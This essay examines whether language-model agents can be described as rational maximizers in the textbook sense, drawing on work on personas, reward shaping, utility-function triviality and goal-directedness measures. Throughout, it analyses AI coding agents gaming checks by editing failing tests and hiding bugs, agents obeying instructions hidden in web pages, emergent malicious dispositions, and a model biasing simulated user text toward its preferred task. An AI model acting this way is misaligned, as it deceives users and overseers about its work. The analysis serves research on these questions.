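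Written specifications have a different problem. *Intelligent Agents* advises designers to base the performance measure on what they want in the environment, rather than on how they think the agent should behave. A specification that requires honesty or tact describes behaviour instead, reasonably, because users care how an assistant behaves as well as what it achieves. But a list of virtues doesn't provide a single score. The textbook's automated taxi should be safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable, and these aims conflict, so someone has to decide how much speed is worth how much safety. A specification that leaves those trade-offs to judgement doesn't define a maximum.

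Some specifications may be better understood as character descriptions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models as partly an attempt to create a new archetype for AI assistants, which post-training then draws out.

Most people who say that an agent is good at its job are relying on an evaluator's score. The score is evidence of how well the agent does by the evaluator's standard, but almost no evidence of what the agent is trying to achieve. Researchers can also infer a utility function from behaviour, for example by fitting one to a model's choices between options. This looks more promising because it is based on what the agent does, but any behaviour at all can be described by some utility function.

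The textbook's performance measure expresses what the designer wants, scores the state of the world, and explains what a rational agent does. For a language-model agent, no single measure fills all three roles. The closest match during training is a reward based on checking the result, and the closest match while the agent runs is the user's instruction, but the two are not guaranteed to agree.

### The goal arrives as a percept

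In the textbook, percepts help the agent predict which action will do well by the performance measure, but the measure itself doesn't come from the percepts. A language-model agent, however, reads what it is supposed to achieve in the same stream of tokens as the output of its commands.

There is a reasonable patch. Give the agent one fixed measure, "do what the user wants", and treat the request as evidence about what that is. If g is a possible goal, M_g its measure and e the percepts so far, the expected score of an action a is:

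E[M | e, a] = Σ_g P(g | e) × E[M_g | e, a]

Suppose the user writes "make the test pass". The agent assigns probability p to the literal reading, on which only the test matters, and 1 − p to the reading on which the user wants the bug fixed and would hate to have it hidden. Trying the repair and reporting the result scores 0.7 on either reading. Trying the repair and then editing the test scores 1 on the literal reading and 0.4 on the other, for an expected score of 0.4 + 0.6p. Honest reporting is therefore better whenever p is below one half. A rational agent goes by what the user probably means, which is close to the fourth edition's description of a machine that is uncertain about its objective.

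The patch turns the maximizing claim into the claim that a particular agent treats "do what the user wants" as its fixed measure of success. This could easily be false. An agent that obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page may have misjudged what the user wants, or it may have no such measure and simply tend to follow instructions wherever they appear. Better evidence about who wrote the text should help in the first case but may do nothing in the second.

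Compaction causes a similar problem, because an agent whose summary has lost an instruction may still be doing what the user wants according to the information it has left.

A language-model agent will usually drop a goal on request. If a user tells it to forget the tests and write documentation, it usually does. A system maximizing "the bug is fixed" for its own sake would have a reason to continue the repair. Both a system maximizing "do what the user wants" and a system with no goal of its own would switch.

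### A predictor that plays characters

One influential view, which alignment researchers were discussing by 2022, is that the underlying model has no goal. It learned to continue text, much of which describes people pursuing goals, so it can continue the story of almost anyone. The same model can write both sides of a negotiation. Each negotiator wants something, but it would be odd to conclude that the network wants both outcomes, or that it minds when the scene ends. Murray Shanahan and colleagues have similarly described chatbots as systems that role-play characters.

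Marks and colleagues extend the idea to post-trained models. On their account, pre-training teaches a model to play many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. It makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals in the same way as Hamlet's.

The character account is more than a change of vocabulary, because it explains some strange results. When researchers train a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, the model also starts expressing a desire to harm people. This wider change doesn't appear when they train it on the same code but change the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code. The difference is hard to explain if the model simply learned to maximize insecure code, since the outputs are the same in both cases. It is easy to explain if the model learned a character, because a programmer who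 adds vulnerabilities unasked is probably malicious, while one who writes them on request is following instructions.

It is unclear whether all of the agency belongs to the Assistant, the character the network plays. By agency, Marks and colleagues roughly mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring about the preferred states. At one extreme, the network simulates the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that is useful. Between these extremes, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then promote engagement even if none of the characters cared about it.

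In one of their experiments, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin to decide the model's task. If the coin lands heads, the task is a harmless probability problem, which the model prefers. If it lands tails, the task is a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue the *user's* words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The model also favored the result that led to its preferred task across 50 variants, whereas the base model typically gave each side about 50%.

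A neutral simulator of users should not bias the coin, so the Assistant's preferences are apparently affecting text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. But when the same researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a notebook file and filled in the file's technical details. One wouldn't expect that from a hidden agent with steady aims. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle much, which seems right.

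If the character view is broadly correct, any claim that the agent maximizes something has to be about the character. There is no particular reason to expect a character to maximize anything, because the people and fictional figures in the training text mostly don't. A good imitation of a conscientious programmer would try fairly hard to fix a bug, get distracted now and then, and be embarrassed to make a test pass by editing it.

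### What reinforcement learning adds

However, developers no longer train models by imitation alone. They also reward models for finishing tasks, and rewards can produce goal-seeking behaviour with no characters involved, as Marks and colleagues accept. For example, networks that began with random weights have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, without seeing any human games.

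Whether something similar happens inside a language model depends on how much post-training adds to what the model could already do. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pre-training text, which suggests that post-training mainly brings out existing abilities. In another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could weaken the character account, although they hadn't noticed this during 2025, when developers scaled up reinforcement learning a lot.

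Suppose reinforcement learning does create new goals. The training algorithm increases reward, but Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this doesn't mean the agent's goal will be reward.

Suppose that early in training the coding agent edits the test in 10% of sessions, which always makes it pass, and attempts a repair in the other 90%, which makes it pass 70% of the time. If the training software gives 1 point whenever the test passes, the average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.73. A standard training method compares each session's reward with that average and makes the actions in above-average sessions more likely. Editing the test always scores 0.27 above the average, while attempting a repair scores 0.03 below it overall. Over many updates the agent edits tests more often, and it doesn't need to represent the reward or want it for this to happen.

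In Turner's view, reward shapes the agent by strengthening whatever computation led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and carry it to the bin. Selecting for reward selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies it, such as clean floors. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people ended up caring about food, friends and children.

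He doubts the idea of a "reward optimizer" but gives a usable definition of it, as an agent that gets lots of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. If the coding agent were a reward optimizer and could edit a file that holds its training score, it would overwrite the score and leave the program broken. Editing the *test* is weaker evidence of reward optimization than it looks, because an agent that cares about passing tests, or that habitually edits whatever blocks it, would do the same.

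Turner limits the argument to model-free policy gradients, a family of training algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without building a model of the environment to plan with. He also writes that he has not analysed training that starts from a pre-trained language model. This omission matters quite a lot because his trash robot learns to like clean floors before it has any idea what reward is, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reward-focused reasoning may already be there for training to strengthen. A language-model agent could therefore still turn out to be a reward optimizer, but someone would have to show this by experiment, since it isn't true by definition.

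### Any behaviour maximizes something

If the training history doesn't reveal the measure, behaviour alone won't either, because any behaviour fits some measure perfectly. Shah proves this in a few lines in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018).

Take any policy π that picks a definite action π(h) after each history h. Define a utility function over histories and actions:

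- U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h)
- U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

A policy can get at most 1 unit of utility per step, so its total over T steps is at most T. The policy π gets 1 at every step, for a total of T, so it maximizes U. Any policy that departs from π on a history it actually reaches gets less.

The proof uses no facts about π, so it works for any agent whose actions are definite, however pointless they are.

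Language-model agents sample their actions, so the proof needs a small adjustment. One option is to include the random seed in the history, so that the history determines the action. Without the seed, the result is even less informative. The expected utility of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' utilities, so randomizing can be optimal only if all the options in the mix are tied. If a coding agent that sometimes starts by running the tests and sometimes by reading the file is maximizing expected utility, it must be indifferent between the two. Ordinary sampling at temperature 1 gives every token some chance, so the only utility functions that fit exactly are those that give every action the highest score.

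Any system can look like a maximizer of expected utility, including one that doesn't pursue any goal in the ordinary sense. Shah makes this point in response to an argument that some people found very persuasive. The argument relies on coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose choices violate certain consistency conditions is following a strategy that some other strategy beats. For example, an agent that pays a penny to swap A for B, another to swap B for C and a third to swap C for A ends up where it started, three pennies poorer. Proponents infer that a very capable system should avoid such losses and so will look like a maximizer of expected utility, and they consider maximizers dangerous. Shah grants that the system will look like a maximizer, but this doesn't show that it pursues a goal.

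*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) likewise argues that coherence still pushes systems towards consistently doing whatever makes favoured outcomes more likely.

Other critics supply the missing premise from training. Developers grade outcomes, and an agent that pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started gets bad grades, so training will select against it. This is a good reply, but this version of the argument relies mostly on training and very little on the theorem. It also depends on what training instils, which is uncertain.

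A better way to give the claim content is to restrict what the measure can be about. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* places value only on the state of the world at a final time, not on the steps along the way. Behaviour can then conflict with a measure. Suppose an agent leaves one program repaired and another with its bug hidden, although both results were available each time. No measure that strictly prefers one result fits both choices, and a measure that rates the results equally would fit any choice between them.

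The textbook already has a restriction of this sort, because a performance measure has to score the environment. Shah's function scores the agent's own actions, so strictly speaking it doesn't qualify. But this restriction rules out little for a coding agent. The textbook allows the measure to score the whole sequence of environment states, and the agent's machine may keep a log of every command. The trivial measure can then be restored by awarding the points for the contents of the log.

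### When the description is worth having

The philosopher Daniel Dennett judges the description by how much it helps with prediction. In what he called the intentional stance, an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires consists in being reliably predictable in this way.

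Shah's utility function fails this test because writing it down requires already knowing what the agent will do. The description "It is trying to fix the failing tests" does much better, because one can predict a hundred tool calls from that short sentence.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply a closely related view, interpretationism, to language models. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. The view can matter even for plain text. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the idea that a model's text can inherit its meaning from human authors, as a photocopy does. But they see a challenge in cases where a model uses a new name for a new thing, which one could explain by saying that the model has intentions.

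Not everyone thinks behaviour is enough. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines internal representations as well as dispositions to act. That seems sensible for deciding whether a model has a mind. The claim that a model maximizes something is more modest, and can be justified mostly by how well it predicts the model's behaviour.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, turns the predictive idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It works as follows:

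1. Choose a utility function U.
2. For each expected utility that a policy could attain, find the most random policy that attains it. This policy assumes as little as possible beyond how well the agent does by U.
3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the agent's actual behaviour.
4. Measure how much better it predicts than a uniform guess.

With q for a predicting policy, Q_U for the set from step 2, and n_t for the number of actions available at time t, this is:

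MEG_U(π) = max over q in Q_U of E_π[ Σ_t ( log q(a_t | h_t) − log(1/n_t) ) ]

For a single decision, the policies in Q_U give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × U(a)), where β sets how strongly U influences the choice. Return to the failing test, and let the agent repair the code, edit the test or give up. Under "the bug is fixed" these have expected scores of 0.7, 0 and 0. Under "the test passes" they have 0.7, 1 and 0. Here is the measure for two invented agents, in bits, where the most that any agent could get is log₂ 3, or 1.58:

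| Agent's choices (repair, edit, give up) | "The bug is fixed" | "The test passes" |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.35 | 0.82 |

As we would hope, the agent that usually repairs the code seems to want the bug fixed, and the agent that usually edits the test seems to want the test to pass. The 0.35 is a little surprising. It arises because step 2 covers low expected utilities as well as high ones, so an agent that reliably *avoids* a goal also gets a positive number.

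MEG doesn't get around the triviality result by itself. Shah's utility function for a deterministic agent predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly and so gets the highest possible score. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the utility function before looking at the behaviour, or by allowing only utility functions over outcomes. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent lacks a goal, since it may lack the ability to achieve it. Some experimenters try to adjust for this.

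*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports conceptual and technical problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. According to the paper, this is also true when researchers look inside the model, because a researcher who probes for goals still has to decide what counts as one.

The invented agents give this objection some support. Removing "give up" from the list of options makes the two measures produce identical numbers for every possible agent. With only two actions, a liking for one result explains any mixture of actions as well as a dislike of the other does. The analyst's choice of options therefore affects the answer. This doesn't make the answer arbitrary, because anyone can check the prediction once the analyst states the options and the measure.

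*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that we can't infer what an agent wants from its behaviour when we don't know how rational it is, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't fix this. An agent that edits the test in 5% of sessions might want working code and occasionally slip, want exactly the mixture it produces, or want broken code and be terrible at getting it. The last explanation is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the agent's competence that can't be drawn from the behaviour alone.

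The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed replacing perfect rationality with bounded optimality, which applies to programs rather than to individual actions. Let L be the set of programs that a given machine can run, and let V(l) be the expected utility of running program l on that machine in a given class of environments. A program l* is bounded optimal if V(l*) ≥ V(l) for every l in L.

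Suppose a program reads every file in the project. It finishes before the deadline in only half of all sessions, and it fixes the bug in 90% of those. If the score is 1 when the bug is fixed and 0 otherwise, its expected score is 0.45. A program that reads only two files and fixes the bug in 70% of all sessions has a higher expected score, 0.7. If no other program on that machine does better, the second program is bounded optimal, even though it fails in 30% of sessions.

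Bounded optimality suits language-model agents rather well, since training is in effect a search through possible programs for one that scores highly. But training doesn't search all of them and may not find the best one. Someone must also supply the utility function from outside, and with Shah's function, every deterministic program is bounded optimal too. Once the utility function is specified, bounded optimality offers a fair standard for failure. A missed repair counts against the claim that the agent maximizes only if some other program, on the same machine and with the same deadline, would have done better on average.

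## How surveys of language-model agents use the textbook categories

Most surveys of language-model agents don't sort the field by the textbook's categories. Surveys are a natural place to check whether specialists find those categories useful, because every survey has to sort its field somehow. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists the organizing idea of thirteen earlier surveys, and none is built around Russell and Norvig's five designs. They usually sort by the parts of an agent, the ways agents collaborate, or the domain agents work in.

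Surveys are good evidence of how the textbook categories are used but weak evidence about the agents themselves. If ten surveys called coding agents "goal-based", that would show the label is popular, but they might use the same label if the agents only followed habits that look like goal pursuit from outside. The surveys are also not independent of each other or of industry. For example, *AI Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) takes much of its account of the five designs from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rather than from the textbook.

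### Keeping the designs or replacing them

Krishnan follows the textbook most closely, repeating its definition of an agent by sensors and actuators, describing a rational agent as one that acts for the best expected outcome, and covering all five designs. Krishnan then adds hierarchical agents, which split a task among lower-level agents, and treats language-model agents as a new category. But Krishnan also writes that the types lie on a spectrum and that many real systems combine them, so it is unclear what the new category is an alternative to. Krishnan also mistakenly calls goal-based agents "rule-based", when in the textbook the reflex agents run on rules.

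In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) argues that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for an old idea. Industry writers use the term for a system that takes a goal, chooses the next step, calls tools and monitors its progress, which is what researchers have meant by an intelligent agent since the 1990s. IBM's example of agentic AI is a home where separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances work together to save energy. Botti points out that this is an ordinary multi-agent system. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) agree that the new terms are buzzwords.

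Botti accepts that language models differ from older agents, which typically had a fixed library of plans, because a language model can break an arbitrary instruction into steps. In Botti's diagram of an agent, a box with a question mark sits between percepts and actions, and a language model is one of several techniques that could fill it. This is convincing as a point about terminology. But the fact that a language model fits in the box supports only the mapping claim, since the maximizing claim is about what happens inside the box.

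Other authors keep the percepts and actions but replace the designs with modules. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early survey, divides the agent into perception, brain and action. In its example, someone asks whether it will rain. The perception module converts the question into a form the model can use, the brain reasons from weather reports, and the action module hands over an umbrella. Arunkumar and colleagues list more modules, including memory, planning, reflection and "profiling", meaning the identity that a system prompt gives the agent.

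*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) sorts the literature by whether models reason, act or interact. It cites Russell and Norvig only for the remark that agency is a central concept in AI. It presents decision-making by rational agents as the concern of symbolic reasoning and game theory, two traditions among several. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the survey, defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt. It describes five styles of interaction, from a single query to reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. The single query doesn't meet the book's definition of an agent, because the model never observes the effects of its answer.

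Modules have probably become the more common way to classify agents because they match what developers build. The five designs differ in how a program chooses its actions. A language-model agent makes most of its choices inside a network whose workings nobody wrote by hand, but a developer still decides what to store, which tools to offer and when to stop the loop.

*Agentic AI* (Abou Ali and Dornaika, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to describe language-model agents in the older vocabulary. The table compares its approach with the others.

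| Survey | What an agent is | Textbook parts kept | Parts dropped | Categories added or substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan | Something that perceives through sensors and acts through actuators | Rationality; all five designs | An explicit performance measure | Hierarchical agents; language-model agents |
| Botti | A system that acts flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives | All five designs | The definition of rationality | Reactive, deliberative, hybrid and belief-desire-intention agents |
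| Xi and colleagues | Something that senses, decides and acts | Sensors and actuators | The five designs; rationality | Brain, perception, action |
| Plaat and colleagues | A model that reasons, acts and interacts | Agency as a central concept | The five designs | Reasoning, acting, interacting |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | A control loop in a partly observable environment | Percepts, actions, policy | The five designs; reward | Core components, cognitive architecture, learning and others |
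| van Duijn and colleagues | Something that acts, observes and adapts | Learning from feedback | The five designs | Three historical types; five interaction styles |
| Guo and colleagues | A loop between system and environment, directed at a goal | Definition by what the agent does | The five designs | A model plus a six-part scaffold |
| Abou Ali and Dornaika | An autonomous system designed to accomplish a goal | Decision processes, as a theoretical language | Older frameworks as accounts of language-model agents | Symbolic or neural; one agent or several |

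### The charge of conceptual retrofitting

Abou Ali and Dornaika reviewed 90 studies from 2018 to 2025 and concluded that the field suffers from "conceptual retrofitting", which means describing language-model agents with frameworks from symbolic AI, where programs reason with explicit facts and rules. They mainly object to using the perceive-plan-act-reflect loop and the belief-desire-intention architecture, which stores an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions as separate pieces of data.

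Abou Ali and Dornaika argue that language-model agents work by sampling text and passing it from one step or model to the next. LangChain, a popular toolkit, links prompts in sequence, AutoGen has several models exchange messages, and CrewAI gives each model a role in a workflow. Abou Ali and Dornaika therefore divide the field into a symbolic and a neural lineage, whose mechanisms they call fundamentally incompatible. In their view, using one vocabulary for both creates a false sense of continuity.

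They have a point about beliefs, desires and intentions. A reader who sees a "belief module" in a diagram will expect a store of facts that someone can inspect and edit. Bădică and colleagues give an example of how language models differ from this. An old knowledge-based system adds a fact to its database when a user tells it one. A language model that is told Google has a new chief executive can use this for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change, so the next user doesn't benefit. Saying that the system believes the fact therefore supports different predictions in the two cases.

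The charge is much weaker against decision processes, which Abou Ali and Dornaika also assign to the symbolic lineage. A decision process describes a problem that a rulebook, a lookup table or a neural network could solve. They treat the partly observable version as a method for tracking explicit beliefs about hidden states, but tracking beliefs is only one way to solve it. They also place deep reinforcement learning in the neural lineage, although its researchers routinely state their problems as Markov decision processes.

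Other surveys formalize language-model agents in the same way. Arunkumar and colleagues use a POMDP with no reward, and *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses one with eight parts, including a reward function and a set of possible user goals. A critic could count both surveys as further cases of retrofitting, so they don't refute the charge by themselves. But in the loop Arunkumar and colleagues describe, the memory can be ordinary text and the policy is a language model, so the formalism evidently works without symbolic machinery. Abou Ali and Dornaika come close to conceding this when they write that decision processes supply a "theoretical language" that modern systems implement in new ways.

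Similarly, the textbook defines an agent by its behaviour, so a difference in mechanism can't show that the definition fails. Guo and colleagues argue much the same, saying that classical definitions specify what an agent must do, while descriptions of the model and scaffold specify how it does it. For them, a system is an agent if it sustains a loop with its environment in service of a goal, whether it uses symbolic rules, reinforcement learning or a language model. They also place the goal outside the agent, as a condition of a particular run, which is fairly close to the textbook's idea that the performance measure starts with the designer or user.

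Engineers have also combined the supposedly incompatible mechanisms. Bădică and colleagues describe NatBDI, which stores an agent's beliefs as ordinary sentences and uses a language-inference model to check whether those beliefs satisfy the conditions of a plan. ChatBDI puts a language model inside a conventional belief-desire-intention structure. Abou Ali and Dornaika themselves recommend hybrids of the two lineages, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of "incompatible".

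The five designs are more open to the charge of retrofitting than the definition is, because they describe mechanisms. Calling a language-model agent "goal-based" is a claim about how it chooses, and a survey that uses the label could be fitting the category to the agent after the fact.

### One model in five designs

*A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) often places language-model agents among the goal-based designs when they don't learn, and notes an overlap with learning agents when they do. This is a sensible reading of an agent that someone has told to fix failing tests. But a developer could put the same model, with the same weights, into any of the five:

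- **Simple reflex.** The scaffold sends the model one test result at a time, with no history. The prompt tells it to answer "retry" if the test timed out and "report" otherwise.
- **Model-based reflex.** The scaffold also keeps a record of edits and test runs. The model follows a fixed rule that depends on the record, such as rerunning any test whose source file has changed since the last run.
- **Goal-based.** The prompt asks for all the tests to pass. The model writes a plan, predicts what each step will do, and revises the plan when a step fails.
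- **Utility-based.** The model proposes several patches and estimates each one's chance of passing. The scaffold calculates an expected score for each patch and applies the best.
- **Learning.** The developer uses test results to update the weights after each session, or the scaffold saves lessons to a file and includes them in later prompts.

Suppose the utility-based version gives a patch 10 points if the tests pass and subtracts half a point for each file changed. Patch A has a 90% chance of passing and changes six files, so its expected score is 9 − 3, or 6. Patch B has an 80% chance of passing and changes one file, so its expected score is 8 − 0.5, or 7.5. The scaffold applies patch B. A version that scored patches only on their chance of passing the tests would apply patch A.

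This version has a utility function that anyone can read, because the developer wrote it into the scaffold. The goal-based label is less certain to fit. In the textbook, a goal-based agent picks an action *because* it predicts that the action will help achieve the goal. A language model with the same prompt might do that, or it might reproduce a familiar routine of running the tests, reading the file, making an edit and running the tests again. A written plan is some evidence of real planning, but writing a plan could be part of the routine. When a survey calls such an agent goal-based, the label may describe the prompt better than it describes how the agent chooses actions.

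The learning label should also be applied carefully. *Generative to Agentic AI* (Schneider, 2025) reports that agents that learn while in use do so mostly by changing their instructions and stored knowledge, because continuously updating a model's weights is still an open problem. Such an agent can therefore lose what it has learned if somebody deletes a file.

### Disputes over the word "agent"

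Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that people use the word too loosely. Two papers at the same AI conference had "agents" in their titles, but one combined language models to make medical decisions, and the other used reinforcement learning to train agents for hide-and-seek and treasure hunts. Anthropic's definition of an agent requires a model to direct its own process and use of tools, while LangChain's requires only that a model decide the control flow of an application. Bent worries that benchmarks with "agent" in the name measure different things, and that lawmakers will adopt whichever definition is easiest to find.

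The complaint is an old one. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term".

Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent: it must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and maintain a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. Basic chatbots and purely reactive or stateless systems don't qualify. Systems that do are graded on five dimensions, such as autonomy and the ability to learn.

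Bent's criteria differ considerably from the textbook's. The reflex vacuum cleaner is a rational agent by Russell and Norvig's definition, but Bent wouldn't count it as an agent. Bent also requires goals that adapt to the environment rather than "fixed optimization targets", so a system that perfectly maximizes one unchanging measure might not qualify either.

Even so, Bent presents the proposal as building on Russell and Norvig, and their book gives some support to both sides. It lists autonomy, persistence, adaptation and the pursuit of goals among the things people expect of computer agents, but its formal definition includes anything that one can view as perceiving and acting. Two authors can therefore cite the book and disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. The broad definition does little harm in analysis, but a law that used it would cover pocket calculators, so Bent is right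 that policy needs a narrower one.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, want researchers to rely less on the concept of an agent. They note that some formal definitions count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents, that nobody has a good way to measure autonomy or intention, and that the assumption of utility maximization comes from models of human choice. They call language-model agents "agentic", meaning that these systems give an impression of agency. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, so far only living things.

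They also argue that a language model computes operations on tensors, which are large arrays of numbers, and that talk of its beliefs and goals adds nothing mathematical and may hide the mechanism. This argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to a chess program, which does arithmetic too. Saying that the program "is protecting its queen" can still help an observer predict its next move, which is Dennett's test for such descriptions.

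The complaint about measurement is stronger, at least for intention. It is less convincing for rationality, because anyone who states a performance measure and a set of environments can score and compare agents. Gardner and Baulin also report the criticism that language-model agents have no goals apart from their prompts. This wouldn't disqualify them as textbook agents, because a textbook agent's performance measure comes from a designer or user. The criticism would matter more to someone who fears that the agents have goals of their own.

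### What becomes of the performance measure

A rational agent needs a performance measure, but surveys drop or move this part of the framework more often than any other. Krishnan writes of the "best outcome" without saying who decides what is best, and Botti refers to "design objectives". Surveys organized around modules treat performance as something for outsiders to evaluate. Xi and colleagues propose to assess usefulness, social ability, values and the ability to keep improving. Arunkumar and colleagues use cost, latency, accuracy, security and stability.

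These are reasonable things to care about, but like the conflicting aims of the automated taxi, they don't form a single measure until someone decides how to trade them off. The lists support the scoring claim, since people can grade these systems, but they neither support nor weaken the maximizing claim.

Surveys that draw on reinforcement learning are more likely to include an explicit reward, but they disagree about how widely to apply it. *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (2025) first separates agents trained on a designed reward from language-model agents with memory and tools, then drops the distinction because the two kinds are merging. Schneider argues that agentic AI doesn't match reinforcement learning one-to-one, because a reinforcement-learning agent optimizes a fairly narrow reward, whereas agentic AI takes on open-ended tasks and may define its own objectives. If an agent did define its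 own objectives, a measure written by its designer would not predict its behavior well.

Van Duijn and colleagues keep the reward and place it in the environment, as is standard in reinforcement learning, but they also let a language model calculate it. In one of their diagrams, the same model chooses the action, predicts the next state and assigns the reward, using a different prompt for each job. This may be good engineering when no better check is available, but Russell and Norvig warned against this kind of self-grading. For example, a coding agent that rates its own patches could give them full marks even if they fail every test.

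The measure is most prominent in Benthall and Clark's *Validity Is What You Need* (2025). They consider the industry's sense of agency "watered down", because splitting a job among several model calls is much like splitting a program into subroutines and needn't change the system's goal. They also doubt that the mathematics of optimal choice is a good test of agency, because there are many trivial ways to satisfy the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Shah's result about utility functions raises the same difficulty.

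Benthall and Clark ask instead whether a system does what its users need. They want designers to turn an organization's goals into metrics and tests, and they want users to check the results, partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes four steps correctly only about 66% of the time. They expect that good tests will often allow a company to replace the language model with something simpler and cheaper. This is close to the textbook's approach, in which the performance measure defines success and any program may be used to achieve it. But the tests only score results, so a company could follow all of this advice without learning what, if anything, its agent is trying to achieve.

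Plaat and colleagues mention one definition that bears more directly on the maximizing claim, which counts a system as an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a coding agent often edits tests, and a developer changes the software so that edited tests no longer count as passing. If the agent was editing tests to make them pass, it should stop once it can tell that the edits don't work, but if it was following a fixed habit, it would continue. We can't tell from published descriptions of agents which would happen, so somebody has to change the consequences and run the agent again.

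## Choice experiments that test for a utility function

In a choice experiment, researchers ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat the question for thousands of pairs, and check whether one utility function accounts for the answers. This is much faster than changing the consequences of an agent's actions and running it again. A model can fail the test because the utility function may score only the outcomes on a fixed list. If it could score the agent's own actions, some utility function would fit any behaviour.

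### Why consistent preferences give a utility function

Suppose the coding agent can end its session by fixing the bug, reporting that the repair failed, or hiding the bug by editing the test. The agent's preferences are *complete* if, for any two of these outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If its preferences are *transitive* and it prefers a fix to a report and a report to a hidden bug, then it also prefers a fix to a hidden bug.

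For a finite list of outcomes, that is enough for a utility function to exist. If each outcome's number is the count of outcomes ranked below it, here 2, 1 and 0, the preferred outcome always has the higher number. If the agent preferred a hidden bug to a fix, its preferences would form a cycle and no numbers could represent them, since a fix would need a higher number than itself. The numbers record only the order, so 100, 1 and 0 would work equally well.

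Order is not enough once the agent has to take chances. An attempted repair is a lottery, which might fix the bug 70% of the time and end in a report otherwise. Preferences have the expected-utility property if the utility of a lottery L is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = Σᵢ pᵢ × U(xᵢ)

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with complete and transitive preferences over lotteries can be described as maximizing expected utility if those preferences also satisfy two axioms, continuity and independence. Continuity means that for any three outcomes the agent ranks, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to the agent as the middle one. Independence means that mixing the same outcome into two lotteries, at the same odds, doesn't change which lottery the agent prefers.

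The example shows how the proof works. We assign a fix a utility of 1 and a hidden bug a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent finds an honest report exactly as good as some gamble between a fix and a hidden bug. If the gamble has a 50% chance of a fix, the report has a utility of 0.5. By independence, we can swap the report for that gamble inside any larger lottery. Trying the repair and reporting any failure honestly is then as good as a 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 chance of a fix, while trying it and hiding any failure is as good as a 0.7 chance. Every lottery reduces to a chance of the best outcome in this way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the bigger chance.

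The theorem can't tell us whether any real agent satisfies the axioms.

### From budget choices to 500 outcomes

The first tests on language models came from economics. One such test checks whether a shopper's choices stay consistent as prices change. Someone who buys basket P when basket Q was affordable, and later buys Q when P would have cost less, has no fixed ranking of the two. Early studies included Chen and colleagues' *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) and Raman and colleagues' *STEER* (2024). Later results were mixed. According to a review in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), one team found models less patient than people, and another found them more consistent in gambling-style tasks.

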